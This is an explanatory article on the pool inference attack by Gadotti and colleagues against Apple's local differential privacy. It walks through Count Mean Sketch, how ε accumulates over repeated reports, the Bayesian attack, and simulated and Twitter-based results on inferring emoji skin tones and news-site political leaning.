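# The pool inference attack on Apple's local differential privacy, by Gadotti, Houssiau, Annamalai and de Montjoye

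## What Apple collects and what local differential privacy promises

The pool inference attack is a statistical method for learning a person's habits from data that their phone or computer deliberately scrambled before sending. Andrea Gadotti, Florimond Houssiau, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye presented it in *Pool inference attacks on local differential privacy* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022, and released an extended version in April 2023. They simulated Apple's system for collecting emoji and website data, using Apple's own settings, and found that anyone who holds enough of one person's scrambled reports can often tell which emoji skin tone that person prefers, or which way their news sites lean politically. People with strong, regular habits are the most vulnerable.

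Apple counts emojis so that its keyboard can suggest popular ones. It also learns on which websites people want videos to play with sound, so that Safari, its web browser, can choose sensible defaults. In *Differential Privacy*, a short overview for the public, Apple acknowledges that what people type is personal. To protect this data, it uses local differential privacy, which it announced in June 2016 and first shipped with iOS 10 and macOS Sierra. The device adds random noise to each record before sending it, so Apple receives only noisy reports.

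In the older, central form of differential privacy, a trusted party stores everyone's raw data and adds noise to the statistics it publishes. In the local form, users don't have to trust even the curator, who collects the reports, because the curator never holds the raw data. *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, Apple's technical paper of December 2017, calls this "a superior form of privacy." De Montjoye stated the promise just as strongly in *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*, an Imperial College London news article, telling Brogan that under a strict implementation, anyone collecting the noisy reports "will never be able to learn anything sensitive about individual users." Strictness depends on a number called ε (epsilon) and on how many reports each device sends.

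### The guarantee

Call the scrambling procedure A. It takes a true item x, such as the emoji someone just typed, and produces a noisy report y. The procedure satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two possible items x and x′ and any possible report y:

e^(−ε) · Pr[A(x′) = y] ≤ Pr[A(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) = y]

Under ε-local differential privacy, no item is more than e^ε times as likely as any other to produce a given report. Seeing the report can therefore change a curator's odds between two items by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0 the factor is 1, and the report does not depend on what the user typed. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, with ε = 4 about 55, and with ε = 8 about 2,981. A larger ε means less noise and weaker protection, and the bound grows exponentially with ε.

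Randomized response, an old survey technique, illustrates these factors. A person asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question randomly either tells the truth, with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε), or lies. At ε = 1 the answer is true 73% of the time, so the respondent can plausibly deny it. At ε = 4 it is true 98.2% of the time. At ε = 8 the survey still satisfies the definition, even though the respondent lies only about once in 3,000 answers.

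Gadotti and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among researchers that ε should not exceed ln 3, about 1.1, at which the odds can at most triple. Apple's engineers maintain that their higher values agree with parameters proposed in the research literature. No theorem determines an acceptable ε, and Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) point out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* that theorists usually treat the choice as a social one.

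### How one emoji becomes a noisy report

Apple's algorithm for emojis is Count Mean Sketch. Suppose a user types a thumbs-up.

1. The phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns any item into a number, here a position between 1 and 1,024.
2. The chosen rule sends the thumbs-up to, say, position 31. The phone writes a row of 1,024 bits with a 1 at position 31 and a 0 everywhere else.
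3. The phone goes through the row and flips each bit, independently of the others, with probability 1/(1+e^(ε/2)).
4. The flipped row and the number of the hash function make up the noisy report, which the phone stores and may later send to Apple.

At ε = 4, Apple's setting for emojis, the flip probability is 11.9%, so about 122 of the 1,024 bits change. The row that reaches Apple typically contains more than a hundred 1s, at most one of which was there before the flipping, and there is a 12% chance that this original 1 was flipped to 0. At ε = 8, the flip probability falls to 1.8% and about 18 bits change.

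| ε | Largest shift in the odds (e^ε) | Chance of flipping each bit | Expected flips in 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 37.8% | 387 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 26.9% | 275 |
| 4 | 55 | 11.9% | 122 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 1.8% | 18 |

The flip probability uses ε/2 because two different emojis produce rows that differ in at most two places. If the thumbs-up belongs at position 31 and the heart at position 700, the other 1,022 bits behave identically whichever of the two the user typed, and so they carry no evidence. Position 31 can shift the odds by a factor of e^(ε/2), position 700 can do the same, and together they reach e^ε, exactly the limit in the definition. (Apple's public overview has the flip probability as 1/(1+e^ε). By the same reasoning a device that followed that formula would have a privacy loss of 2ε. The technical paper uses ε/2 and proves the guarantee for it, and Gadotti and colleagues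 follow the paper.)

Hashing adds some protection because several items can share a position. With 2,600 emojis and 1,024 positions, each position has two or three emojis on average, and when the thumbs-up and the heart share one, nobody can tell from the report which of the two the user chose. For Apple's list of 250,000 web domains, the average is about 244 per position. Gadotti and colleagues note that ε does not measure this protection. The overlaps also change with the hash function, so the heart and the thumbs-up may share a position in one report but not in the next.

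What can Apple do with such a mess? It has the reports of millions of people, and it knows the flip rate. Apple's web article on the system describes the server's side as a large table with one row for each hash function and one column for each position. The server adds each incoming report to the row of its hash function, after rescaling the bits so that the flips cancel out on average. To count thumbs-ups, it looks up the thumbs-up's position in every row, averages the entries, and subtracts what other emojis would contribute by chance through shared positions. With n reports and m positions, the estimate is

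m/(m−1) · (average entry − n/m)

and Apple's engineers prove that it is right on average, with an error that grows only with the square root of the number of reports. By their formula, a million reports at ε = 4 give a count with a typical error of about 430. That is tiny next to the most popular emoji, "Face With Tears of Joy", which more than a quarter of English-speaking users of Apple devices use, according to MacRumors' *Here's How Apple Improves the iOS and Mac User Experience* (2017). At ε = 1 the typical error would be closer to 2,000, so a curator who wants good counts of rarer emojis has a reason to prefer a larger ε.

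### Apple's published settings

Apple collects these reports only from people who agree to share analytics, which they can choose when setting up a device and change later. They can also view the reports, which on an iPhone appear in the analytics data under the privacy settings, in entries that begin with "DifferentialPrivacy". Apple's sample emoji report is 128 bytes (1,024 bits) long and is shown with ε = 4.

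For emojis, Apple's paper uses a list of 2,600 with ε = 4, and the overview allows at most one report a day. For Safari's auto-play feature, the paper uses a list of 250,000 web domains with ε = 8, and the overview allows up to two reports a day. Other kinds of data have their own values of ε, such as 2 for the types of health data people record.

The device adds noise as soon as the user types an emoji. It stores the noisy reports for a while, randomly selects a few, up to the daily limit, and sends those over an encrypted connection. Someone who types two hundred emojis a day therefore sends no more reports than someone who types two. Because the selection is random, the reports are most likely to come from the emojis a person uses most, which matters for the attack.

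Apple's figures are not entirely consistent. Some version of its overview was public by early November 2017, when The Loop's *Differential Privacy paper from Apple* quoted it, but copies differ. One copy, archived from Apple's Russian site in February 2022, gives ε = 4 for auto-play and a retention period of up to 18 months. The digital rights group Access Now reported a maximum of three months in *Differential privacy, part 3*, written soon after Apple released its description. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, gives ε = 16 per user per day for auto-play, which corresponds to two reports at ε = 8. The Russian copy is undated and still refers to iOS 11 and macOS High Sierra, both from 2017. It may reflect a later change of policy, or the copies may have differed from the start. Gadotti and colleagues use the paper's value,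 ε = 8.

### What many reports add up to

All these values of ε describe a single report. Apple's paper is open about this: the guarantee is "event-level", and an event is, for example, one typed emoji. People type emojis for years, though, and the definition has a simple rule for repetition, which researchers call composition. If one report can shift the odds by a factor of e^ε, and the device draws fresh noise for the next one, then two reports can shift them by e^ε times e^ε. The exponents add up:

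ε_total ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The sum on the right bounds a user's total privacy loss. With one emoji report a day at ε = 4, the bound reaches 28 after a week, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of more than a trillion. After 180 days it reaches 720, which allows a factor of e^720, a number with more than 300 digits. A bound that large rules out nothing in practice, but it is only an upper limit, and the actual privacy loss may be far lower.

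The bound rises faster for auto-play. Gadotti and colleagues assume one report a day for both web domains and emojis, but Apple's stated maximum for auto-play is two, each with ε = 8. At that maximum, the bound grows by 16 a day and passes 720 within seven weeks.

Tang and colleagues were the first to study how Apple handled this accumulation. They published in September 2017, before Apple had described its system in any detail, so they had to reverse engineer it by decompiling the relevant parts of macOS Sierra, following the code as it ran, and editing its configuration files to see what changed. They found that each item had an ε of 1 or 2. Emoji had ε = 1 and one report a day, and used a different algorithm from the one Apple later published. New words had ε = 2 and two reports a day. Search lookups added at most 1 to the total ε each day, and "deep links", which open a particular place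 inside an app, added up to 10.

The permitted privacy loss across the four applications totaled 16 a day. The actual maximum was lower at the time, 6 a day on the Mac, where the deep-link feature did not yet seem to exist, and 14 on iPhones with iOS 10.1.1. More seriously, Tang and colleagues found that the system renewed the allowance every day and let unused amounts roll over, so a user who typed no emojis for 20 days accumulated an allowance of 20 reports. They found no lifetime cap. Apple disputed their conclusions, saying its system gave far more protection than they acknowledged.

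A lifetime cap on privacy loss was technically possible. Access Now read the code of RAPPOR, the comparable system in Google's Chrome browser, and found that it had permanent budgets. For most metrics, all reports of the same value together could use up an ε of at most 4.39, though this cap did not cover similar values. Access Now concluded that the loss in Apple's system, as measured by ε, was "unbounded in the long run", although it also judged the protection strong in practice.

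In the 2022 paper, Gadotti and colleagues wrongly credit Tang and colleagues with discovering that Apple uses ε = 4 for emojis and ε = 8 for web domains. Those values come from Apple's own paper of December 2017. They do not appear in the 2017 study by Tang and colleagues, which found ε = 1 for emojis in the released software and ε = 2 in a test version of iOS 11. If anything, this slightly strengthens the case against Apple's settings, because the values do not rely on reverse engineering.

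Apple's overview concedes that it is "theoretically possible" to learn about a user's activity from a large number of that user's reports, but doesn't specify how many. It gives this risk as the reason for the daily limits and adds that Apple attaches no identifiers to the data.

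## How the attack infers a preference from noisy reports

Gadotti and colleagues' attack uses many reports from one user to infer which group of items the user favors, without having to recover the item behind any single report. For example, a person who favors one skin tone uses it across dozens of emojis, and that pattern can be detectable even when every individual emoji stays hidden.

It is almost impossible to identify the emoji behind a single report. At Apple's setting of ε = 4, the noisy row holds about 123 ones. The hash function sends roughly 310 of the 2,600 emojis to those positions, and nothing in the report distinguishes them. An attacker who doesn't know which emojis are popular would guess right about 0.3% of the time. Even without the noise, the emoji could remain uncertain because of hash collisions, where different emojis share a position. Apple counts these collisions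 as "further deniability" for the user.

Collisions protect the user much less over many reports. The emojis that share a position with the medium-light thumbs-up change from report to report and come from all skin tones equally, while the user's preference stays the same. After enough reports, the accidental matches are spread about evenly across the tones, so the favored tone has more matches than the others. When Gadotti and colleagues removed the hashing from their simulation and kept only the bit flips, the attack did almost exactly as well.

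Tests based on one report at a time can therefore be too reassuring. Gadotti and colleagues mention an evaluation by Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, who applied randomized response to 1990 US census data and found good protection even at ε = 4.8. The attacker in that evaluation saw a single report and tried to recover the answer behind it. Arcolezi and Gambs (2023), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, ran similar attacks on eight mechanisms at ε = 2. For a mechanism that hashes each item to a single bit, the measured privacy loss was only about a quarter of the theoretical loss.

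Arcolezi and Gambs (2025), in *Revisiting Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, treat the recovery of a single item as the fundamental attack and pool inference as a special case that builds on it. They argue, correctly, that if one report reveals the item, an attacker with more reports or more background knowledge can only do better. But an attacker who can't recover the item from one report may still learn the user's preferred group from many, as happens with Count Mean Sketch. A low success rate on single reports is therefore weak evidence of safety for someone who sends one every day.

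### The pool inference game

Gadotti and colleagues define the attack as a game between a user and an attacker, in four steps.

1. The user picks n items, each independently of the others, according to fixed habits. The device adds fresh noise to each item, which produces n noisy reports.
2. The attacker chooses k pools. A pool is a group of items with a revealing trait in common. No item may be in two pools, but the pools can differ in size.
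3. The user sends the n noisy reports to the attacker.
4. The attacker names one pool and wins if it is the user's preferred pool, meaning the one from which the user is most likely to pick.

The emoji version has six pools, one for each skin tone, and each contains the same 228 emojis in that tone. The medium-light thumbs-up and the dark thumbs-up are separate items on the list, so a hash function sends them to unrelated positions. The other 1,232 emojis belong to no pool, and Gadotti and colleagues call them neutral.

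Two numbers measure how exposed a user is. Relevant interest, γ (gamma), is the share of the user's picks that fall in any of the pools. Polarization, δ (delta), is the share of those picks that fall in the preferred pool. Suppose someone types 100 emojis, of which 60 are neutral, 30 are medium-light and 10 are spread over the other five tones. Then γ is 40/100, or 0.4, and δ is 30/40, or 0.75. With six pools, δ is always above 1/6, because the preferred pool must hold more than an even share of those picks.

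The attacker knows the algorithm, the full list of items, ε, the length of the row and all the hash functions. The attacker also holds the n reports and knows that they came from the same person. Whether Apple could link reports like this depends on its internal safeguards. The attacker doesn't know the true items, the user's habits, γ, δ or the preferred pool. The curator is the natural candidate for the attacker, because encryption makes it hard for an outsider to get the reports.

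In the game, the attacker makes one guess about one set of pools. A real attacker could keep the reports and rerun the analysis with other pools, such as emojis grouped by gender, so an attack that fails with one set of pools may still reveal the person's preference with another.

### From reports to a probability

The attack uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. The attack considers k hypotheses, one for each pool the user might prefer.

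Before seeing any reports, the attacker in Gadotti and colleagues' paper considers every pool equally likely to be preferred. The attacker also considers all values of γ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and all values of δ between 1/k and 1. An attacker with background knowledge could do better. For instance, if the target lives in a city where most people are white, the attacker might consider the lighter tones more likely from the start. Gadotti and colleagues describe this refinement but did not test it.

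Next comes a simple model of the user, who first chooses a pool and then an item within it. If pool i is the preferred one, the model gives an item z the probability Φ(z | i, γ, δ), which is:

- γδ · s(z), if z is in the preferred pool
- γ(1−δ)/(k−1) · s(z), if z is in one of the other pools
- (1−γ) · s(z), if z is neutral

Here s(z) is the item's estimated share of all use within its own group. For the user with γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.75, the model gives 30% to the medium-light pool, 2% to each of the other five pools and 60% to the neutral emojis. Because s(z) only compares items within a group, a skin tone's general popularity does not bias the guess toward it.

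The third ingredient is the probability that a given item would have produced a given report. The attacker knows which hash function the device used, so they can write down the clean row for any emoji and count the places where it differs from the noisy row. If d of the m bits differ, and ξ is the chance that any one bit flips, the probability of that noisy row is

ξ^d · (1−ξ)^(m−d)

For any one report, this formula takes only two values. An emoji whose position holds a 1 in the noisy row has two fewer differing bits than one whose position holds a 0, so it is e^ε times as likely to be the source, or about 55 times at ε = 4. Each report therefore divides the emojis into a smaller, more likely group and a larger, less likely one. Collisions need no special treatment because emojis that share a position always get the same value.

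The score of a pool combines all of this:

score(Pᵢ) ∝ ∫₀¹ ∫₁⸝ₖ¹ ∏ₜ [ Σ_z Pr(yₜ | z) · Φ(z | i, γ, δ) ] dδ dγ

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each report yₜ, the sum covers every emoji z the user might have typed, so the attacker never has to settle on one. Each term multiplies the probability of the report given z by the probability that this user would pick z. The product then combines the results for all n reports, and the two integrals average over every possible γ and δ, with δ running from 1/k to 1. The averaging comes after the multiplication because all the reports come from one person, whose habits are the same throughout.

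The attacker guesses the pool with the highest score. Dividing that score by the sum of all k scores gives a confidence value, which is the model's probability that the guess is right. The attacker can set a threshold and make no guess about anyone whose confidence value falls below it. A high threshold excludes most users but leads to fewer mistakes about the rest.

### A worked example

A much smaller example, which does not come from Gadotti and colleagues, shows how the evidence builds up. Two pools contain one emoji each, A and B. The emojis never share a position, there are no neutral emojis, and ε is 4. The attacker knows that the user picks their favorite 80% of the time, but not which emoji is the favorite.

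Only the bits at A's and B's positions matter. Each has an 11.9% chance of flipping, so when the user types A, the report has a 1 for A and a 0 for B with probability 0.881 × 0.881, or 77.6%. When the user types B, both bits must flip to produce that pattern, which happens 1.4% of the time. A user who favors A types A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the pattern appears in 0.8 × 77.6% + 0.2 × 1.4%, or 62.3%, of their reports.

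| Bits in the report | If the favorite is A | If the favorite is B | Effect on the odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's bit is 1 | 62.3% | 16.7% | multiplied by 3.7 |
| Only B's bit is 1 | 16.7% | 62.3% | divided by 3.7 |
| Both are 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | none |
| Both are 0 | 10.5% | 10.5% | none |

Suppose the attacker collects seven reports: four show only A's bit, one shows only B's, and two are uninformative. A user who favors A would produce about this mix in a week. The odds start at 1 to 1. Each report showing only A's bit multiplies the odds for A by 3.74, and the one showing only B's divides them by 3.74. The final odds are 3.74³, or about 52 to 1, which is a 98% probability that the user favors A.

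The noise weakens this attack surprisingly little. An attacker who saw the true emoji each time could multiply the odds by at most 4 per observation, because 80% is four times 20%. At ε = 4, the noise lowers that factor to 3.7 and makes about a fifth of the reports useless.

Not knowing the 80% figure lowers the attacker's confidence more. If the attacker averages over every δ from one half to 1, as the real attack does, the same seven reports give odds of only about 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%.

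### Why the real task is harder

Neutral emojis slow the attack down. Suppose the user in the example types A or B only 20% of the time and otherwise uses emojis at other positions. A report that shows only A's bit is now often the result of noise, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.8 instead of 3.7. Reaching odds of 52 to 1 then takes a surplus of about seven reports for A instead of three. Building that surplus takes about 77 reports, or eleven weeks at one a day.

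Large pools are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the attacker treats all 228 emojis in a pool as equally popular. The pool's score then depends on how many of its emojis have a 1 at their position. Random flips alone produce about 27 such matches per report. Typing an emoji from the pool raises the average by less than one, while the count varies by chance by about five between reports. Over many reports, the total increase grows in proportion to their number, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the preference emerges slowly.

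The attack works much better when the attacker knows which emojis are popular. Gadotti and colleagues assume that use within each pool follows a Zipf distribution, in which a few items account for most of the total. Under their formula, the top emoji in a pool gets about a quarter of the pool's use, and the top ten get more than 60%. An attacker who knows this can give a lot of weight to a match at the thumbs-up's position and almost none to a match for an emoji that hardly anyone types, which makes a pool of 228 emojis act more like a pool of ten or twenty. In simulations with pools as large as 400 emojis, the attack became almost perfect when use was concentrated on very few of them.

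Gadotti and colleagues therefore test two attackers. The weak attacker knows nothing about popularity and treats all items in a group alike. The strong attacker has estimated popularity from a million noisy reports by other users. This is a modest assumption if the attacker is the curator, because estimating popularity is the purpose of Count Mean Sketch. Estimating popularity also doesn't require linking reports to the users who sent them, so a curator could discard identifiers for years, build up good estimates, and only then start keeping one target's reports together.

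### Assumptions and other mechanisms

The model assumes that each pick is independent of the one before, but people repeat emojis, sending three hearts in a row, for example. Apple devices send at most one randomly selected emoji report a day, which breaks up most of these runs and probably makes the assumption more realistic. Attacks of this general kind can also work without independence. In *Privacy risks of continuous location sharing under local differential privacy*, Gürsoy and Simitçioğlu (2026) study people who report their location continuously. Each position depends heavily on the last, and the attacks use that dependence to recover more.

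The model also assumes that everyone has the same tastes within a pool. For example, it assumes that a person who favors dark-toned emojis uses the dark thumbs-up about as often, relative to other dark emojis, as the population does. Gadotti and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption by randomly distorting each simulated user's tastes. Moderate distortion weakened the strong attacker only a little, but with extreme distortion the attack on emojis did hardly better than guessing.

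The noise must also be independent across reports, as it is in Count Mean Sketch, where the device makes new random bit flips for every report. Some other systems, including Google's RAPPOR, store a noisy answer and reuse it, so the model would need changes to handle them.

The attack also works on any other mechanism that treats each item separately, as long as the attacker can calculate or estimate Pr(yₜ | z), the probability of a report given an item. Only this term changes. Gadotti and colleagues suggest applying the attack to SpotMe, a system that adds noise to people's locations, where the pools would be groups of places.

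Gürsoy (2024), in *Longitudinal attacks against iterative data collection with local differential privacy*, worked out the probabilities for six other mechanisms, including a version of RAPPOR that draws new noise each time. That attack is simpler because the user's true value, such as a browser's home page, never changes, so the attacker can try to infer the item itself. At ε = 2 or 4, the attacker typically found the exact value less than 20% of the time from one report, but could find it more than 80% of the time from nine or eleven reports.

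Apple's Hadamard Count Mean Sketch, which finds websites that drain the battery or use too much memory, also fits the conditions. The device hashes the web domain to one position in a row of 32,768, puts a 1 there, and applies a Hadamard transform, which spreads the 1 over the whole row as a pattern of plus and minus signs. It then picks one entry at random, flips its sign with probability ξ′ = 1/(1+e^ε), which is 1.8% at Apple's ε of 4, and sends that one bit with the indices of the entry and the hash function. The attacker checks for each domain whether the bit matches the sign that domain would have produced. If the domain is the true one, the bit matches with probability 1−ξ′ and differs with probability ξ′.

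Gadotti and colleagues give this formula but did not test the attack on the Hadamard version. The attack would probably need more reports there, because a single bit matches about half of all domains, whereas a Count Mean Sketch report at the same ε narrows the likelier candidates to about an eighth of the list.

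## What the tests found and how it compares with the formal privacy loss

Gadotti and colleagues tried the attack on simulated emoji users, on simulated readers of news sites, and on emojis that real people had posted on Twitter. Each simulation had 150,000 rounds of the pool inference game, with a new user in every round. The program drew the user's preferred pool, relevant interest (γ) and polarization (δ) at random, picked items to match, and added noise with Apple's settings.

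The attacker can decline to guess when confidence is low, so Gadotti and colleagues measure both precision, the share of guesses that are right, and the null rate, the share of users for whom the attacker makes no guess. They plot one against the other for every possible confidence threshold and summarize the results with the area under the curve, AUC-PN, which is the average precision over all null rates. Random guessing scores 0.17 with six pools and 0.20 with five, and a perfect attack scores 1.

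| AUC-PN | 7 reports | 30 reports | 90 reports | 180 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis (ε = 4), weak attacker | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Emojis (ε = 4), strong attacker | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Emojis, no protection | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| News sites (ε = 8), weak attacker | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| News sites (ε = 8), strong attacker | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| News sites, no protection | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

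The strong attacker scored 0.88 on emojis after 180 reports but was right about only 64% of users when guessing for everyone, so the score is not the share of users guessed correctly. The score stays below 1 even in the rows without protection, where the attacker sees the true items, because someone who favors one skin tone may happen to use another more often in a given week.

### Emoji skin tones

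In the emoji test, the attack depended heavily on knowing which emojis are popular. After one week of reports, the strong attacker guessed correctly for 29% of all users and for 48% of the tenth of users with the highest confidence values. After 90 reports, it made no mistakes on the most confident 5% (7,500 simulated people). The weak attacker guessed correctly for 19% of users after a week and only 31% after six months.

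The attack's success also varied greatly from user to user. With 90 reports, the strong attacker was right more than 80% of the time about users with γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.67. It was right less than 20% of the time about users with γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.17, but these users spread their choices almost evenly over the six tones, so they have hardly any preference to infer.

The strong attacker's score after 180 reports fell from 0.88 to 0.79 when users' tastes within each skin tone differed moderately from the population's. It fell to 0.37 and 0.22 with the two largest differences.

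These scores don't estimate how many real people are exposed, and Gadotti and colleagues say this was not their aim. They drew γ and δ uniformly, so a user who types skin-toned emojis 90% of the time was as likely to appear as one who types them 10% of the time.

### The political leaning of news sites

For the second test, the attacker sorted 60 English-language news sites into five pools, using the ratings of AllSides, which classifies news outlets by political leaning. The pools held 14 left, 13 lean-left, 13 center, 10 lean-right and 10 right sites. To save computing time, the simulation used a list of 2,000 web domains instead of Apple's 250,000. The weak attacker got the same scores in a smaller run with the full list.

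Even the weak attacker scored 0.72 with one week of reports. After 90 reports, the strong attacker was right 91% of the time about a user who made 20% of their visits to the 60 news sites and strongly favored one group (δ = 0.83). It was right 40% of the time about a user who read more diverse sources (δ = 0.33), and 25% of the time, barely above chance, about users who made less than 1% of their visits to those sites.

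The news test has less noise than the emoji test, and its pools are much smaller. At ε = 8, random flips produce about 0.2 accidental matches per report for a pool of 12 sites, compared with about 27 for an emoji pool at ε = 4. A visit to one of the 12 sites produces a match 98% of the time. Small pools also share fewer hash positions with one another, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

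Pool size alone strongly affects the score. When Gadotti and colleagues made all emojis within a pool equally popular, the score after 180 reports was 0.89 for pools of 10 emojis, 0.69 for pools of 50, 0.43 for pools of 200 and 0.35 for pools of 400. When they lowered ε to 4 in the news test, the weak attacker's scores fell to 0.40, 0.63, 0.81 and 0.88, almost the same as the strong attacker's scores on emojis. Those lower scores may be more relevant to Apple's users, because one archived copy of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives ε = 4 for auto-play.

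Removing the hashing changed each score in the news test by at most 0.01, because collisions between sites, like those between emojis, cancel out over many reports.

The news test is less realistic than the emoji test in one important respect, because it assumes that any visit to a website can produce a report. According to Apple's technical paper, Safari records a domain when the user plays media that the browser had blocked, or lets media that started automatically continue. Someone who only reads articles would not be recorded. Apple's examples of sites where most people want sound are streaming services, online courses and other video sites, so news may make up a small part of many people's reports. Some people may also send fewer than one report a day. The attack is more plausible against someone who regularly watches videos on partisan news sites. Apple allows two reports a day, so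 such a person could send 90 in about six weeks.

### Real emojis from Twitter

The third test used people's real habits in choosing emoji skin tones. Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2020) had collected tweets to study these habits in *Emoji Skin Tone Modifiers*. They found that people who use the tones mostly choose one close to their own skin color, so a preferred tone can reveal something sensitive. Users were also consistent, changing an emoji's tone from one use to the next less than 4% of the time.

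From this dataset, Gadotti and colleagues took users with at least ten emojis and kept each user's first 180. They ran the strong attack on about 18,000 people who had used at least one emoji that supports skin tones, and estimated emoji popularity from a separate group. When the attacker guessed for everyone, precision was above 0.5 at every number of reports. For the 20% of users about whom the attacker was most confident, it was 0.61 after seven reports and 0.825 after 180. To reach 0.95, the attacker had to guess only for the 10% about whom it was most confident.

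Real users used emojis that support skin tones less often than simulated users did, which makes the attack harder, but they stuck to one tone much more consistently, which makes it easier. These emojis made up less than a fifth of emoji use for about 72% of real users, compared with 20% of simulated users. Polarization was above 0.8 for 75% of real users, compared with about 24% in the simulation. Among real users with δ above 0.8 and γ of at least 0.4, the attack's precision after 90 reports was between 0.82 and 0.9.

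Many people had posted fewer than 180 emojis, so Gadotti and colleagues repeated their histories until they reached that number. A history of 53 emojis, for example, appears more than three times in the same order. Each copy gets fresh noise, but the repetition may make people's habits look steadier than they would over six months of real typing. On the other hand, the attack used each person's first emojis, which may not reflect their long-term preference, and Gadotti and colleagues expect this to lower its success.

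A bigger problem is that random guessing is a weak baseline, because real preferences are not spread evenly over the pools. With six pools, a random guess is right one time in six, so a precision of 0.5 is three times chance (the paper's "2.5 times" uses a baseline of one in five). But there are only five skin-tone modifiers, so the sixth pool must be the default yellow, which is very common. In a random sample of Twitter users, Robertson and colleagues found that the average user with a profile photo applied a tone to 42% of the emojis that allow one, and the average user without a photo to 31%. An attacker who ignored the reports and always guessed yellow might therefore be right about half the time or more.

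This makes the overall figure hard to interpret. Precision was already above 0.5 after seven reports, although seven emojis from a typical user in this group include only one or two that support skin tones. A tendency to guess yellow could explain some of that early success. The published results do not separate people who prefer yellow from people who prefer a skin tone, whom a correct guess could harm more. The higher precision among confident guesses is better evidence that the attack works on real people, but it also combines the two groups.

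### Knowing which guesses to trust

The attack's confidence values are well calibrated, so about 70% of guesses made with 70% confidence are right. An attacker can therefore tell from the noisy reports alone which guesses are reliable. This makes a modest average success rate more worrying, because an attacker with millions of users' reports could ignore most people and act only on the near-certain cases, which would mostly involve people with strong, regular habits.

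The attacker's confidence values were well calibrated in the simulations, which is unsurprising because Gadotti and colleagues drew the users' habits from the same uniform ranges that the attacker assumes. The values were also accurate on the Twitter data, which is a harder test because real habits do not follow those ranges.

### Attack success and the sum of ε

Gadotti and colleagues' results show that the total formal privacy loss does not reliably measure practical risk. Their attack was not always more successful when the total was larger, and its success could differ substantially between cases with the same total. Earlier critics, such as Tang and colleagues, had judged Apple's system mainly by its formal privacy loss, whose daily total exceeded what theorists usually accept.

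Gadotti and colleagues repeated the news test with the weak attacker at different values of ε. The table gives the attacker's score, with the sum of the ε values in brackets.

| ε per report | 7 reports | 30 reports | 90 reports | 180 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 (0.7) | 0.20 (3) | 0.20 (9) | 0.20 (18) |
| 1 | 0.23 (7) | 0.29 (30) | 0.36 (90) | 0.40 (180) |
| 4 | 0.40 (28) | 0.63 (120) | 0.81 (360) | 0.88 (720) |
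| 8 | 0.72 (56) | 0.90 (240) | 0.96 (720) | 0.97 (1,440) |

At ε = 0.1 per report, 180 reports have a total privacy loss of 18. That allows the odds between two possibilities to shift by a factor of up to about 66 million, which is almost no guarantee. Yet the attacker scored 0.20, exactly chance level, so the total greatly overstates the risk from this attack here.

Comparing systems by the sum can also make the less safe one look safer. With 180 reports at ε = 1, the sum is 180 and the score is 0.40. Seven reports at ε = 4 give the same score with a sum of 28, and seven reports at ε = 8 give a higher score, 0.72, with a sum of 56.

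Publishing both ε and the number of reports is still not enough to show how well the attack would work. After 180 reports at ε = 4, the weak attacker scored 0.40 on emojis and the strong attacker scored 0.88, although the formal privacy loss was the same. The attackers differed only in what they knew about popularity.

The low scores at small ε in this test are unlikely to reflect a poor attack. When the attacker's model matches the users' real behavior, no strategy beats choosing the most probable pool. The weak attacker's model was wrong only about the popularity of individual sites, and that error made almost no difference at ε = 8. Gadotti and colleagues compared values of ε only for news sites, not for emojis.

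### Why the sum misleads

When ε is small, the evidence in each report shrinks much faster than ε does. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) proves a limit on how well one report can distinguish two sets of habits. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities with which two users pick each item, and M₁ and M₂ the resulting probabilities of each noisy report. Then

D(M₁‖M₂) + D(M₂‖M₁) ≤ min{4, e^(2ε)} · (e^ε − 1)² · ‖P₁ − P₂‖²

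D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which one report raises the log odds for the true user. The distance ‖P₁ − P₂‖ ranges from 0 for users with identical habits to 1 for users with no item in common. For small ε, the limit on the right-hand side is close to ε² times the squared distance, so cutting ε to a tenth cuts the limit to about a hundredth, while the sum falls only to a tenth.

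A news reader with γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.75 picks from the preferred group 30% of the time and from each other group 2.5% of the time. An attacker wants to know whether this person prefers the left or the right group. At ε = 0.1, the theorem implies that 180 reports would typically multiply the odds for the correct group by no more than about 1.1, which explains why the attacker did no better than chance.

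The square rule breaks down at larger ε, but Apple's error formula for Count Mean Sketch gives a rough guide. The noise that each report adds to a count has a variance of about e^(ε/2)/(e^(ε/2) − 1)². This is 400 at ε = 0.1, 3.9 at ε = 1 and 0.18 at ε = 4. An attacker who looks for extra matches in a pool faces the same noise, so the number of reports needed is proportional to its variance. By this estimate, 180 reports at ε = 1 carry about as much evidence as eight at ε = 4, compared with seven in the simulation.

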